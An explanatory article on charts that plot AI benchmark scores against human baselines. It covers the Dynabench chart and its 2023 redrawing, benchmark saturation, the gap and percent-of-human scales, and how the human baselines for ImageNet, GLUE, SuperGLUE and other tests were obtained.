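# Charts of AI benchmark scores against human performance, and how to read them

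## What the chart shows and where it came from

Charts of AI benchmark scores against human performance are line graphs that show how well artificial intelligence (AI) systems have scored on standard tests over the years, with human performance as a fixed horizontal line. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues drew the best-known chart for *Dynabench* (2021), a paper on language technology by researchers at Facebook and several universities. They wanted to persuade other researchers that the tests were becoming less useful. Three of them redrew the chart with another colleague in 2023. Other people have copied it or made similar charts, often to show how fast AI is improving.

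### Reading the picture

The horizontal axis is time, and in the 2021 version it runs roughly from 2000 to 2020. The vertical axis shows the position of AI relative to two fixed points, because the tests have different scoring rules and a 90 may be poor on one test and superb on another. The starting point, at −1, is the early AI score from which progress on that test is measured. The human baseline, at 0, is the score that stands for human performance, whether measured or only estimated. Every test has its human baseline at the same height, so one horizontal line, the human line, represents all of them. A curve at −0.5 means that AI has closed half the distance between its starting point and the human baseline. The point where a curve rises above 0 is the crossing, when the best AI score passes the human baseline.

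On the left of the chart, the curves for handwriting (a test named MNIST) and speech (Switchboard) rise slowly. Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that they took more than a decade to approach human level. On the right, the curves for reading (SQuAD) and general language tasks (GLUE) are close to vertical. The curve for ImageNet, a test of image recognition, lies in between. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), the post in which Facebook's researchers launched the project behind the paper, reports that it took about 18 years to reach human level on MNIST, about six to pass it on ImageNet and about one on GLUE.

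SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, has one of the steep curves, but it seems to have joined the chart only in 2023. Potts (2021), one of the co-authors, showed what appears to be the original plot in an April 2021 talk, *Towards more meaningful benchmarks for natural language understanding*. The legend on the slide lists six tests, and SuperGLUE is not among them. The 2023 data cover twelve tests, as reproduced in Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024).

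| Test | What the system has to do | On the chart since |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Name the digit in an image of handwriting | 2021 |
| Switchboard | Transcribe recorded conversations | 2021 |
| ImageNet | Choose the right category for a photograph | 2021 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Answer a question by picking out words from a Wikipedia passage | 2021 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Do the same, and recognise questions that the passage does not answer | 2021 |
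| GLUE | Complete a set of short language tasks, such as judging whether a review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another | 2021 |
| SuperGLUE | Complete a harder set of language tasks | 2023 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation of a described scene | 2023 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects | 2023 |
| GSM8K | Solve school arithmetic problems that take several steps | 2023 |
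| HumanEval | Write short computer programs that work | 2023 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Solve reasoning problems from a larger collection, chosen because earlier models did worse on them than people | 2023 |

### Two meanings of saturation

The caption of the 2021 figure calls it a plot of "benchmark saturation over time". The authors used "saturation" loosely. In Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, the 2023 company blog post that carried the redrawn chart, they explained it as the best systems starting to surpass human performance. Other writers use the term more strictly, to mean that the top systems score so near a benchmark's ceiling that it no longer tells them apart. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), defines saturation in roughly this stricter way.

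*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a saturation index that measures how well a benchmark still separates the best models. It takes the gap between the first and fifth highest scores and divides it by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance in the choice of questions could produce. If the result is R, the index is exp(−R²). The index is near 1 when the top five models are too close to separate and near 0 when they are clearly spread out. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the paper treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n.

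Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and a human baseline of 84%, and the five best models score between 85% and 97%. The gap between the first and fifth models is 12 points, its standard error under this method is about 4, R is about 3 and the index is about 0.0001. All five models are above the human baseline, but the test still separates them very well. If the fifth model improves to 96% and the first stays at 97%, the index rises to about 0.86, and the test becomes nearly useless for ranking them. The human baseline plays no part in either calculation.

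Models can also bunch together far below the ceiling, on a task that is too hard for all of them. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and use "saturation" only for bunching near the highest level that models have reached. They found saturation in 29 of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, though that count depends somewhat on their choices. Their ranking of the benchmarks is more reliable than their labels. When they used the full number of questions instead of its square root, the order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label on a five-band scale from "very low" to "very high".

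The 2021 chart shows where the leading score crosses human performance, but a reader can't tell from it whether a test is saturated in the strict sense. That depends on whether the test still separates the top models, and the chart leaves out the scores of the models just behind the leader.

### An argument against the tests

Kiela and colleagues placed the chart on the first page of their paper to open an argument about natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They acknowledged that shared tests had set the field common goals, let researchers compare models on equal terms, and led to real progress. But tests that were meant to last were quickly becoming too easy. The creators of GLUE had written in 2018 that solving it was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods", the techniques that adapt a model trained on one kind of data to a new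 task. Models passed its human baseline within about a year. By the time of the Dynabench paper, models already outscored people on SuperGLUE too.

According to the paper, practitioners knew that machines had not acquired human command of language, despite what the chart might suggest, because models that beat the human baseline still failed on simple challenge examples and in everyday use. The paper attributed this largely to the tests. A fixed set of questions contains accidental patterns, and a model can gain points by learning them instead of the skill. Meta AI gave the example of a test with questions about pictures, where the answer to "how many" is very often "2". A model that has learned this can do well without counting anything.

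These authors saw the steep curves as a symptom of tests that were poor proxies for language ability. Potts's 2021 talk follows the same order. The plot appears in a part about a "golden age" for language understanding, under the heading "Benchmarks saturate faster than ever", and the next part covers the mistakes that systems make. The chart is evidence that models were passing human baselines sooner, but it cannot show that the tests were poor proxies, because the curves would look the same if the models had really learned the skill. The authors relied on separate studies for that claim.

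### What Dynabench put in their place

Their remedy was a test that changes as models improve. Dynabench, which opened in September 2020, is a web platform where people write questions for a model and try to make it fail. It works in rounds:

1. Researchers choose one or more of the best current models as the target.
2. People write examples that they expect the target to get wrong, and see its answer almost at once.
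3. Other people check the examples that fooled it, to make sure that the model was at fault and the question was fair.
4. The examples become test material and training data. Once newer models can handle most of them, a new round begins with those models as the target.

Meta AI illustrated the second step with a restaurant review in which the writer praises the tacos and then complains that "it stinks" to be unable to return soon. A person immediately sees that the review is favourable, but a model may classify it as negative because of the complaint.

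The platform began with four tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. Its main measure was the share of submitted examples on which the model made an error that other people confirmed. In the 2021 paper, the shares were about 33%, 34%, 35% and 44% respectively, over sets of roughly 20,000 to 170,000 examples. Kiela and colleagues took these figures as clear proof that language processing was far from solved.

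They show that determined people could find many errors, but they are poor estimates of how often the same models would fail on ordinary text, since the writers were trying to cause failures. The comparison with humans is also lopsided, because an error counts only if other people agree on the right answer. The procedure therefore selects items that humans get right.

The authors raised several objections themselves. Text written to fool a model may be unnatural. They cited work on question answering in which training only on such text made models worse at ordinary questions, though training on both kinds avoided this. Writers might also focus on the quirks of one model, and later models might forget what earlier ones had learned. The authors suggested using several different models as targets and scoring new models on every past round, along with any good fixed test. Adversarial examples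 also cost more, at about a dollar each, compared with 50 to 64 cents for examples in the older fixed datasets they considered. They hoped the new tests would last long enough to justify the extra cost.

The most important objection for the chart is that if the questions change with every round, a score from one year does not mean the same as a score from the next. *Dynabench* replies that the field already lived with this, as machine translation contests set new material each year and nobody compares scores across them. That is a fair answer for researchers who want to rank this year's models, but it gives up the long curve. A changing test has no single starting point or human baseline, so the Dynabench system could not have supplied a line for its own paper's opening figure. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a companion system that moved further from a single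 number by ranking models on speed, memory use, fairness and robustness as well as accuracy.

### The 2023 redrawing

The figure spread more widely than the proposal it introduced. In 2023, its makers wrote that "key scientists and publications", including the journal *Science*, had used it as a quick way to show accelerating progress. They did not object to this use, but they complained that the plot had become "hopelessly outdated".

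Contextual AI's post has three plots: the original, a new one for recent tests of language models, and a third that lays the new curves over the old. The added benchmarks include SuperGLUE, HellaSwag, MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and BIG-Bench Hard. Contextual AI kept the original scale and stated its rule for the starting point, which was the best AI result reported in the paper that introduced each benchmark.

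The newer curves were slightly less steep, which the authors attributed to two changes. Researchers had built much harder tests after models quickly beat GLUE and SuperGLUE. They had also begun to test models with few or no worked examples of the task, whereas earlier models had usually been trained on it. The curves on the combined chart therefore reflect different testing conditions as well as different tests, which is easy to miss when they share one axis. The authors still saw the new benchmarks rapidly approaching saturation. They described HellaSwag as basically solved, and models still lagged noticeably behind the human baseline only on BIG-Bench Hard.

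They also held to their old argument, opening the post with the complaint that the ability to gauge AI had "never been worse" and naming static benchmarks as a key cause. Dynabench had moved from Meta (formerly Facebook) to the engineering consortium MLCommons in 2022, and the authors reported that its adversarial datasets were still far from solved.

The main later versions, including the separate chart that Stanford's AI Index draws from its own selection of tests, are these:

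- 6 December 2022: Our World in Data, essay
- 2 April 2024: Our World in Data, interactive chart
- April 2024: Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024)
- April 2025: Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025)
- April 2026: Stanford HAI, 2026 report

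## How a test score is turned into a position relative to humans

The charts described so far use one of two formulas to turn a raw score, such as 93% of questions answered correctly, into a position relative to humans. The 2021 chart and its redrawings use the gap scale, which measures how far AI has moved from an early score towards the human baseline. The Stanford AI Index uses the percent-of-human scale, which divides the AI score by the human one. The two scales always put AI on the same side of the human line, but they can differ a good deal in how far from the line they put it.

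### The gap scale

Contextual AI gave the formula in its 2023 post:

position = (X − H) / |S − H|

X is the AI score being plotted, H is the human baseline, and S is the starting point, the best AI result in the benchmark's own paper. The vertical bars mean the absolute value of the difference between S and H. Our World in Data multiplies the result by 100, so its curves start at −100 instead of −1.

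GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options each, makes a convenient example. Stanford HAI puts expert human validators at 81.2% and the best AI result of 2025 at 93.0%. Its reports also imply an early AI score of 38.8%, since the 2025 edition records a gain of 48.9 points between 2023 and 2024, and the 2026 edition gives 87.7% for o3, the OpenAI model that led in late 2024. With 38.8 as the starting point:

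(93.0 − 81.2) / |38.8 − 81.2| = 11.8 / 42.4 = +0.28

AI has exceeded the human baseline by 28% of the gap between its starting score and that baseline. On Our World in Data's version, the same result would be +28.

The vertical bars matter when S is larger than H. This happens on any test that counts errors, where a lower score is better. The formula then puts the starting point at +1 and the curve falls towards zero, so a chart maker has to reverse the sign to make progress point upwards. S can also be larger than H on an ordinary test, if the first AI systems tested already beat the human baseline. The curve then starts above the human line, so the chart shows no crossing.

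### The percent-of-human scale

The AI Index formula is shorter:

position = X / H

X is now the score of the best model in a given year, and the chart shows the result as a percentage. For GPQA Diamond, 93.0 / 81.2 gives 114.5%. There is no starting point, so the bottom of the scale is a raw score of zero. Stanford HAI explains that a value of 105% means a model "performs 5% better than the human baseline". It would be safer to say the model's score is 5% higher, because that need not reflect 5% more of any skill.

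*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test on which AI scored below the human line. It gave AI agents (systems that carry out a task step by step on their own) 369 tasks in real computer programs, such as spreadsheets, email and image editors. A script written for each task checks whether the agent achieved the goal. People completed 72.36% of the tasks, and the best model the paper tested completed 12.24%. By the time of the 2026 AI Index, the leading score was 66.3%.

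| | GPQA Diamond | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline (H) | 81.2 | 72.4 |
| Starting point (S) | 38.8 | 12.2 |
| AI score (X) | 93.0 | 66.3 |
| Difference in percentage points | +11.8 | −6.1 |
| Percent-of-human scale | 114.5% | 92% |
| Gap scale | +0.28 | −0.10 |

The agent's shortfall on OSWorld was 6 points, 8% or 10%, depending on the scale. The 10% is the easiest to misread. A value of −10 on Our World in Data's axis means that a tenth of the original gap was still open, not that the agent was 10% worse than people. The 92% can also mislead, since an agent at 92% of human performance was failing a third of the tasks. The 2026 AI Index's figure of "close to 100%" for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, also seems to be a percentage of human performance.

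Agents have since scored above the human baseline on OSWorld. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the test, against 72.4% for people. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) gives 83.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results table, listed an agent at 90.2% in August 2026. If the original human baseline and starting point still suit the repaired tasks, 90.2% is 125% of human performance, or +0.30 on the gap scale.

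A model's score relative to the human baseline also depends on how the test was run. OpenAI first reported 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which is 89% of the human baseline. It then reported 74.0%, or 102% of the baseline, after a new setting let the model see screenshots at their original resolution, with no retraining.

For a single test, the two scales produce curves of the same shape, because each formula only shifts and stretches the raw scores. If p is the AI score and s is the starting point, both as fractions of the human baseline, then the gap-scale position is (p − 1) / (1 − s). On GPQA Diamond, s is 0.478, so the gap scale makes the 14.5% lead look 1.9 times as large. On OSWorld, where the first models did very badly, s is only 0.17 and the factor is 1.2. These differences in factor become a problem when a chart plots several tests on the same axis.

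### What guessing is worth

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MMLU, puts random guessing at 25.0% on its four-option questions and estimates expert performance at 89.8%. Random guessing therefore scores 28% "of human performance" on the AI Index scale. It scores 31% on GPQA Diamond, and would score 53% on a yes-or-no test with a human baseline of 95%.

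OSWorld has no answer options, so random clicking earns almost nothing. Its floor is still above zero, because some tasks are impossible and an agent that declared every task impossible would get credit for those.

A chance level well above zero makes weak systems look better than they are. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 43.9% on MMLU, which is 49% of the expert estimate. But it had covered only 29% of the distance between guessing and the experts. To get that second figure, subtract the chance level C from both scores before dividing:

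(X − C) / (H − C) = (43.9 − 25.0) / (89.8 − 25.0) = 0.29

The same correction makes strong systems look better too. The 93.0% score on GPQA Diamond goes from 114.5% to 121% of the human level, because the human score also includes some points that guessing would give.

The gap scale has no fixed value for guessing either. Chance comes out at −1.33 on GPQA Diamond and −1.58 on MMLU, both below the −1 where the curves begin, so −1 doesn't mean "no ability". At the start of the MMLU curve, the best model in the MMLU paper had already covered 37% of the distance from guessing to the expert estimate. The corresponding figure for GPQA Diamond is about 25%.

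### How high a curve can go

A perfect score on the percent-of-human scale is 100/H, where H is the human score in percent, so the human baseline limits how far above the human line AI can rise. ImageNet leaves the least room. The AI Index uses its "top-5" version, in which a system offers five labels for a photograph and is right if the correct one is among them. Human accuracy on this version is usually quoted as about 95%, so even a perfect system would reach only about 105% on the chart.

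| | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing, percent-of-human scale | 28% | 31% | near 0% |
| Perfect score, percent-of-human scale | 111% | 123% | 138% |
| Perfect score, gap scale | +0.25 | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| One raw point, percent-of-human scale | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| One raw point, gap scale | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.017 |

The lower the human baseline on a test, the further above it an AI system can score. A perfect score would put an agent at 138% of the human baseline on OSWorld and an image classifier at 105%. The difference comes entirely from the human scores, because people lost more marks on OSWorld than on the image test. It does not measure how good either AI system is, though a reader could easily take it to mean that AI had beaten people by far more at using a computer than at recognising pictures.

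A curve that flattens just above the human line may do so because the score is near its maximum, not because progress has stopped. A system that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on ImageNet makes 90% fewer errors, but its curve rises by only 0.9 percentage points.

### What a strong start does to the slope

The gap scale also has a ceiling, but its distinctive feature is that every curve starts one unit below the human line, whether the original gap was large or small. That unit equals 60 percentage points on OSWorld but only 41 on MMLU. If AI improved by 10 percentage points a year on both tests, the MMLU curve would rise by 0.24 units a year and the OSWorld curve by 0.17, so AI would appear to be improving faster on MMLU.

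The size of the gap depends partly on which models the benchmark's creators happened to test. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3. The three smaller ones did little better than chance, scoring at most 26.0%, and the largest scored 43.9%. A different model, UnifiedQA, which its developers had trained on other question-answering datasets, scored highest, at 48.9%, and Contextual AI's rule takes that score as the starting point.

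| Starting point on MMLU | Gap to the expert estimate | Rise per year at 10 points a year | Years from −1 to the human line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.0 (best of the three smaller GPT-3 models) | 63.8 | 0.16 | 6.4 |
| 43.9 (largest GPT-3) | 45.9 | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| 48.9 (UnifiedQA) | 40.9 | 0.24 | 4.1 |

The first row shows what the rule would have given if the paper had covered only the three smaller GPT-3 models. Every row has the same human baseline, the same later models, and the same date on which AI reaches the human line. Only the slope and the time the climb appears to take differ.

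The effect becomes extreme when the first models already score close to humans. Suppose the human baseline is 87% and the best early model scores 85%. A later model that scores 91% is only four percentage points above the human baseline, but it would stand at +2 because it is twice as far above the baseline as the early model was below it. The percent-of-human scale would put the same model at 105%.

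### Accuracy or errors

Researchers can report any accuracy score as an error rate instead, and this choice greatly changes the result on the percent-of-human scale. The best ImageNet systems reach about 99% accuracy on the top-5 measure, compared with about 95% for people. The systems' accuracy is therefore about 4% higher, but people make about five times as many errors (5% against 1%). Both comparisons describe a system that labels about 990 of a thousand photographs correctly and a person who labels about 950 correctly.

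The size of the gap on GPQA Diamond also depends on whether one compares scores or error rates. The AI's score is 14.5% higher than the human experts' score, but the experts' error rate of 18.8% is 2.7 times the AI's 7.0%. The choice also matters when the AI scores below humans. With a score of 66.3% on OSWorld, the leading agent had 8% fewer successes than people and 22% more failures.

Comparing accuracies and comparing error rates are both reasonable, but each has a drawback. Accuracy hides large differences near the top of a test, and someone who has to deal with the mistakes has good reason to count them. But when error rates are small, slight changes in them can greatly change their ratio. If a few wrong answers in ImageNet's answer key added half a point to the system's 1% error rate, its fivefold advantage would shrink to about threefold, while its lead in accuracy would barely change.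 If the system made no errors, the ratio would have no finite value.

The gap scale avoids this problem. With the GPQA error rates and a starting point of 61.2%, its formula gives (7.0 − 18.8) / |61.2 − 18.8| = −0.28. This matches the result from the accuracy scores except for the sign, which the chart maker has to reverse anyway. The size stays the same because each error rate is 100 minus the accuracy score, and the 100s cancel in both subtractions. This is useful for a chart that includes speech recognition, where researchers usually report the share of words that a system gets wrong.

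### Comparing one curve with another

The choice of scale can change which test shows the bigger lead over humans. Claude Opus 5's 83.4% on OSWorld is 115.3% of the human baseline, slightly more than the 114.5% for the best 2025 result on GPQA Diamond. On the gap scale, GPQA Diamond has the larger lead, at +0.28 compared with +0.18 for OSWorld, because the first models tested on it scored closer to the human baseline.

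Two curves at the same height need not represent equal skill, because the formula doesn't make results on different benchmarks equivalent. At −0.5 on the gap scale, an AI system correctly answers 60% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, correctly answers 69% on MMLU or completes 42% of the tasks on OSWorld. A gap of zero means that the system has matched expert validators on GPQA Diamond, computer science students on OSWorld or an estimated expert on MMLU.

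Distances are also hard to compare, even within one test. Both formulas give every percentage point the same weight, but questions differ in difficulty. A test might have 60 easy questions, 30 moderate ones and 10 that almost no one can answer. A model that goes from 60 to 70 has learned to answer some moderate questions, while one that goes from 90 to 100 has solved all the hardest, yet both curves rise by the same amount. If the answer key is wrong for the last ten questions, the rise from 90 to 100 doesn't measure skill.

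### The case for a common scale

Scores for handwriting, speech and programming must be rescaled to appear on one chart, because a word error rate and a share of working programs have no common unit. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), which describes tests for AI systems that do research, makes the same argument for rescaling its own scores. It places each result between the score a trivial method would reach, such as random guessing, and the best result known to be attainable. *NeuralBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret brain activity, sets a dummy model at 0 and a perfect score at 1, but acknowledges that noise in the recordings makes a perfect score unattainable.

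Scales like these handle guessing better than either human-based formula does, but *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) points out that the upper end can be harder to set than the lower one. The paper also considers ranking the models instead, which removes the need for a scale but discards how far apart the models are. None of these methods includes a human score, so anyone who wants to know when AI overtook people on a test has to add one.

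The two human-based scales always agree on whether a result is above the human line, because X − H is positive exactly when X / H is greater than 1. The starting point, chance level and ceiling don't affect this, nor does switching from accuracy to errors, provided the chart maker keeps track of which direction is better. On GPQA Diamond, o3 crossed the line in late 2024 with a score of 87.7%, which is 108% on one scale and +0.15 on the other. The AI Index plots only one point a year, so it shows the year of a crossing but not the month.

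This agreement holds only while the human baseline stays the same. For MMMU, a test of college-level questions with diagrams and tables, Stanford HAI's 2025 report used a human score of 82.6%, while its 2026 report uses 88.6%, labeled as the best human expert. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.6% in December 2025, which is 106% of the older baseline and 99% of the newer one. Whether AI passed human performance on MMMU that year therefore depends on which baseline is used.

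The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar scale, which its developers used to combine test results while building an AI model. They raised the upper reference score as stronger models appeared, and they warn that combined scores are directly comparable only when they use the same set of references. Likewise, a chart maker who adopts a new human baseline has to recalculate every earlier point on the curve.

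## Who the humans behind the line were

The human line looks the same for every test but stands for very different people. The ImageNet figure comes from one person who had practised on 500 photographs. The figures for the main language tests come from crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The MMLU figure is an estimate that combines exam results with guesses.

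| Test | Human baseline | Who the humans were | Preparation | Pay and pace | Measured or estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (top-5) | 94.9% | One annotator, on 1,500 photographs | 500 practice photographs | About one photograph a minute | Measured |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 8.3 points below the best system in 2023 | One crowdworker per question, scored against other workers | Task instructions | $9 an hour, five questions in two minutes | Measured |
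| SQuAD 2.0 | 4.1 points below the best system in 2023 | Majority answer of about five crowdworkers | Task instructions | $10.50 an hour, one question a minute | Measured |
| GLUE | 87.1 | Majority answer of five crowdworkers, on up to 500 questions per task | 20 practice examples per task | $17 an hour | Measured |
| SuperGLUE | 89.8 | Majority answer of five crowdworkers on four tasks; figures from earlier papers on the other four | Up to 30 practice examples per task | $23.75 an hour on the four new tasks | Measured |
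| MMLU | 89.8% | Imagined experts in 57 subjects | None | None | Estimated |

The matching figures for SuperGLUE and MMLU are a coincidence.

The human scores for GSM8K and HumanEval are harder to trace. Contextual AI put both benchmarks on the 2023 chart, but its post gives no human score for either and does not mention anyone taking the tests. The scaling formula needs a human score, so Contextual AI must have used some value. If it chose 100%, on the grounds that a competent person could solve every problem, AI could reach the human line but never cross it, whereas a value of 90% would make a crossing possible.

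### One trained annotator on ImageNet

Labelling an ImageNet photograph is harder than saying what is in it, because there are 1,000 categories, including more than 120 breeds of dog, and a newcomer does not know what is on the list. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues found the task so hard for untrained people that they relied on two annotators who practised first (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Andrej Karpathy wrote the web page for the test, which showed a photograph beside the full list of categories, with 13 example pictures for each. The annotator chose five categories per photograph. Some pictures of dogs, birds and monkeys took several minutes.

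The human baseline of about 95% is the score of one annotator, who practised on 500 photographs, labelled 1,500 from the test set and had an error rate of 5.1%. A second annotator practised on only 100, labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the right category in the list.

In 2014 that score was still better than that of the year's winning model, GoogLeNet, which had an error rate of 6.8% on the same 1,500 photographs. In 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported what its authors believed was the first published result to surpass humans on the task. They added that it did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

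The crossing would have fallen in a different year if different people had been tested. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes an informal trial in which five untrained people, drawn from the researchers and their friends, used Karpathy's page. Each spent as long on each photograph as they had patience for. They scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. The winning model of 2012 scored 84.7%, already above their median but below the best of them.

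Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) ran a much more careful, year-long comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Trained people first went through 40,000 photographs and recorded every label that fitted, so that neither a person nor a model would lose a point for naming one object in a picture instead of another. Five trained people then took the full test with 1,000 categories. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five.

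| Humans on ImageNet | Human score | When AI matched or passed them |
|---|---|---|
| Median of five untrained people | 81% | 2012 |
| Second annotator, 100 practice photographs | 88.0% | By 2014 |
| First annotator, 500 practice photographs | 94.9% | 2015 |
| Best of five trained people, improved answer key | Scored differently | 2020 |

The chart's date of 2015 is one defensible choice within an eight-year range. The last row changes both the scoring and the people, so it does not show how much of the five-year delay came from better-trained humans. Shankar and colleagues also found that people were still 4% more accurate than the best model on the 590 categories of objects. That subset presumably leaves out the dog breeds and other animals, which are the hardest part of the test for humans.

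The first annotator's mistakes suggest how much further training could have raised the line. The annotator got 76 of 1,500 photographs wrong, an error rate of 5.1%. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 28 of these errors to fine distinctions, mostly between similar animals, and 18 to categories the annotator did not realise were on the list. They expected specialists to make fewer errors of the first kind and more practice to reduce the second. Without the 18 errors from overlooked categories, the error rate would have been 3.9%, better than the 4.5% that AI Impacts gives for the leading model of 2015. Without either kind, it would have been 2.0%.

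Two people together also do better than one. On 204 photographs that both annotators labelled, both were wrong on five, an error rate of 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet. Russakovsky and colleagues call this figure "optimistic". A real pair would have to decide which of them to believe whenever they disagreed.

### Crowdworkers on the language tests

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi et al., 2023) reviews how researchers obtained the human scores for SQuAD and other language tests. For SQuAD 1.1, the test's creators collected at least three crowdworkers' answers to each question, then treated one as the human's attempt and the others as the answer key. The human score therefore measures how often workers chose the same words, which is not quite the same as how often they were right, because a question often has more than one acceptable answer.

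Suppose a question has two good answers, "May 1940" and "in May 1940", and 70% of workers choose the shorter one. If an answer must match the key word for word, a worker scored against two others will match at least one of them 79% of the time. A system that has learned to always give the shorter answer will match 91% of the time, a lead of 12 points, even though it understands the passage no better than the workers do. This effect could explain part of the 8.3-point lead that the best systems had over humans on SQuAD 1.1. SQuAD 2.0 used the majority answer of several workers as the human attempt, which reduces the human disadvantage, and the lead there was about half as large.

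The GLUE baseline is better documented. In the spring of 2019, models were improving quickly on GLUE's nine tasks, and Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, tested whether people were still ahead. They hired crowdworkers, gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, and turned away anyone who got fewer than 65% of the examples right. Five workers answered each test question, and the majority answer counted. The resulting average was 87.1, compared with 83.9 for the best model.

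Nangia and Bowman called this a conservative estimate. A low estimate was safe for their purpose, because if barely trained people beat the best model, models must still have had room to improve on the test. It is much less useful for showing that AI has overtaken people, yet that became its main use within two months, when the best model reached 88.4. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) carefully described this as passing "the level of non-expert humans", but the chart omits "non-expert".

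The workers' biggest disadvantage was their lack of practice. One GLUE task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. The models had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, and the workers had seen 20. The workers scored 59.5 on F1, a measure that rewards finding the duplicates without raising false alarms, and the best model scored 72.7. Nangia and Bowman then retrained BERT, a leading model from Google, on smaller sets of examples:

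| Training examples for the Quora task | BERT's F1 score | Compared with the workers' 59.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 364,000 | 72.1 | Higher |
| 5,000 | 61.0 | Higher |
| 1,000 | 55.8 | Lower |
| 500 | 51.2 | Lower |

The researchers found it difficult to write short instructions that matched Quora's labels. Much of the model's advantage may therefore have come from learning how Quora distinguishes duplicate questions from similar ones, which a person cannot learn from 20 examples.

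To test this, they looked only at questions on which all five workers agreed, since those were less likely to involve unclear instructions. The workers' average rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, which widened the human lead from 6.6 points to 10.2. The comparison favours people, because it discards questions on which at least one of them went wrong. But on a paraphrase task, BERT went from 4.6 points ahead on all the questions to 1.3 points behind on these, which fits their explanation that vague guidelines had held the workers back.

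Experts would also have raised the line, though perhaps not by much. An earlier study had tested linguistics PhD students on the GLUE task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and they scored 71.3 against the crowdworkers' 66.4. Using the students' score for that task raises the human GLUE average from 87.1 to about 87.6, which is still below the model's 88.4.

### How solid the SuperGLUE figure is

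Wang and colleagues measured human performance more carefully for SuperGLUE. Workers practised on up to 30 examples per task, had to do at least as well as the median worker to qualify, and earned $23.75 an hour. Wang and colleagues published the full instructions. They tested workers this way on four of the eight main tasks and took the human scores for the other four from earlier papers, whose methods differed.

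SuperGLUE's designers also used human scores to help choose its tasks. They wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do and the models of the time could not, so they tested people and BERT on the candidates and dropped several where BERT was ahead or close. On PAWS-Wiki, a paraphrase test, for example, BERT scored 91.9% and the human baseline was 84%. This screening makes sense for building a hard test, but it means that the initial human lead of nearly 20 points came partly from the choice of tasks and doesn't measure how far people were ahead of AI in language as a whole.

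Declerck and colleagues found that by 2023 the best systems were ahead of the human baseline on six of ten tasks, which included two extra diagnostic sets. They also found that people had answered the whole test on only three of the ten, and they call this difference between the human and system test sets "the most glaring problem". On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 100 questions and the systems answered 3,245.

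A small random sample makes the human score imprecise, but it does not bias the score in AI's favour. People scored 89.0% on their 100 BoolQ questions, with a 95% margin of error of about six points either way, so the best system, at 92.4%, could easily be less accurate than people. The same imprecision affects the tasks that humans appear to win. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, people got all 100 of their questions right and the best system scored 99.4% on 500. A person with a true error rate of 2% would get 100 out of 100 about one time in eight.

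Errors in the answer key are more worrying, because they can favour the system. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as "an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo". The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the answer in the key is "true". A careful reader answers "false" and loses the point, while a system trained on thousands of examples from the same source may pick up patterns that lead it to the recorded answer. In MultiRC, a reading test, the key marks "Mass of the object" correct and "The object's mass" wrong as answers to the same question.

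People also fell furthest behind on MultiRC, with an F1 score of 81.8 against 89.6 for the best system. Since SuperGLUE averages eight tasks, raising the human score on one task by 10 points would lift the human line by 1.25 points. A few faulty tasks could therefore move the line by several points. However, Declerck and colleagues found their examples by looking through the data and did not estimate how common the errors are.

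They also gave 25 people at a Danish conference on language technology six items from WiC, a SuperGLUE task that involves deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. One item pairs "the line was dead" with "a dedicated line". The answer key counts the two uses of "line" as the same, but 14 of the 25 people thought they were different. Six items are far too few to correct the WiC baseline, but they show that an "error" in the human score can be a reasonable difference of opinion.

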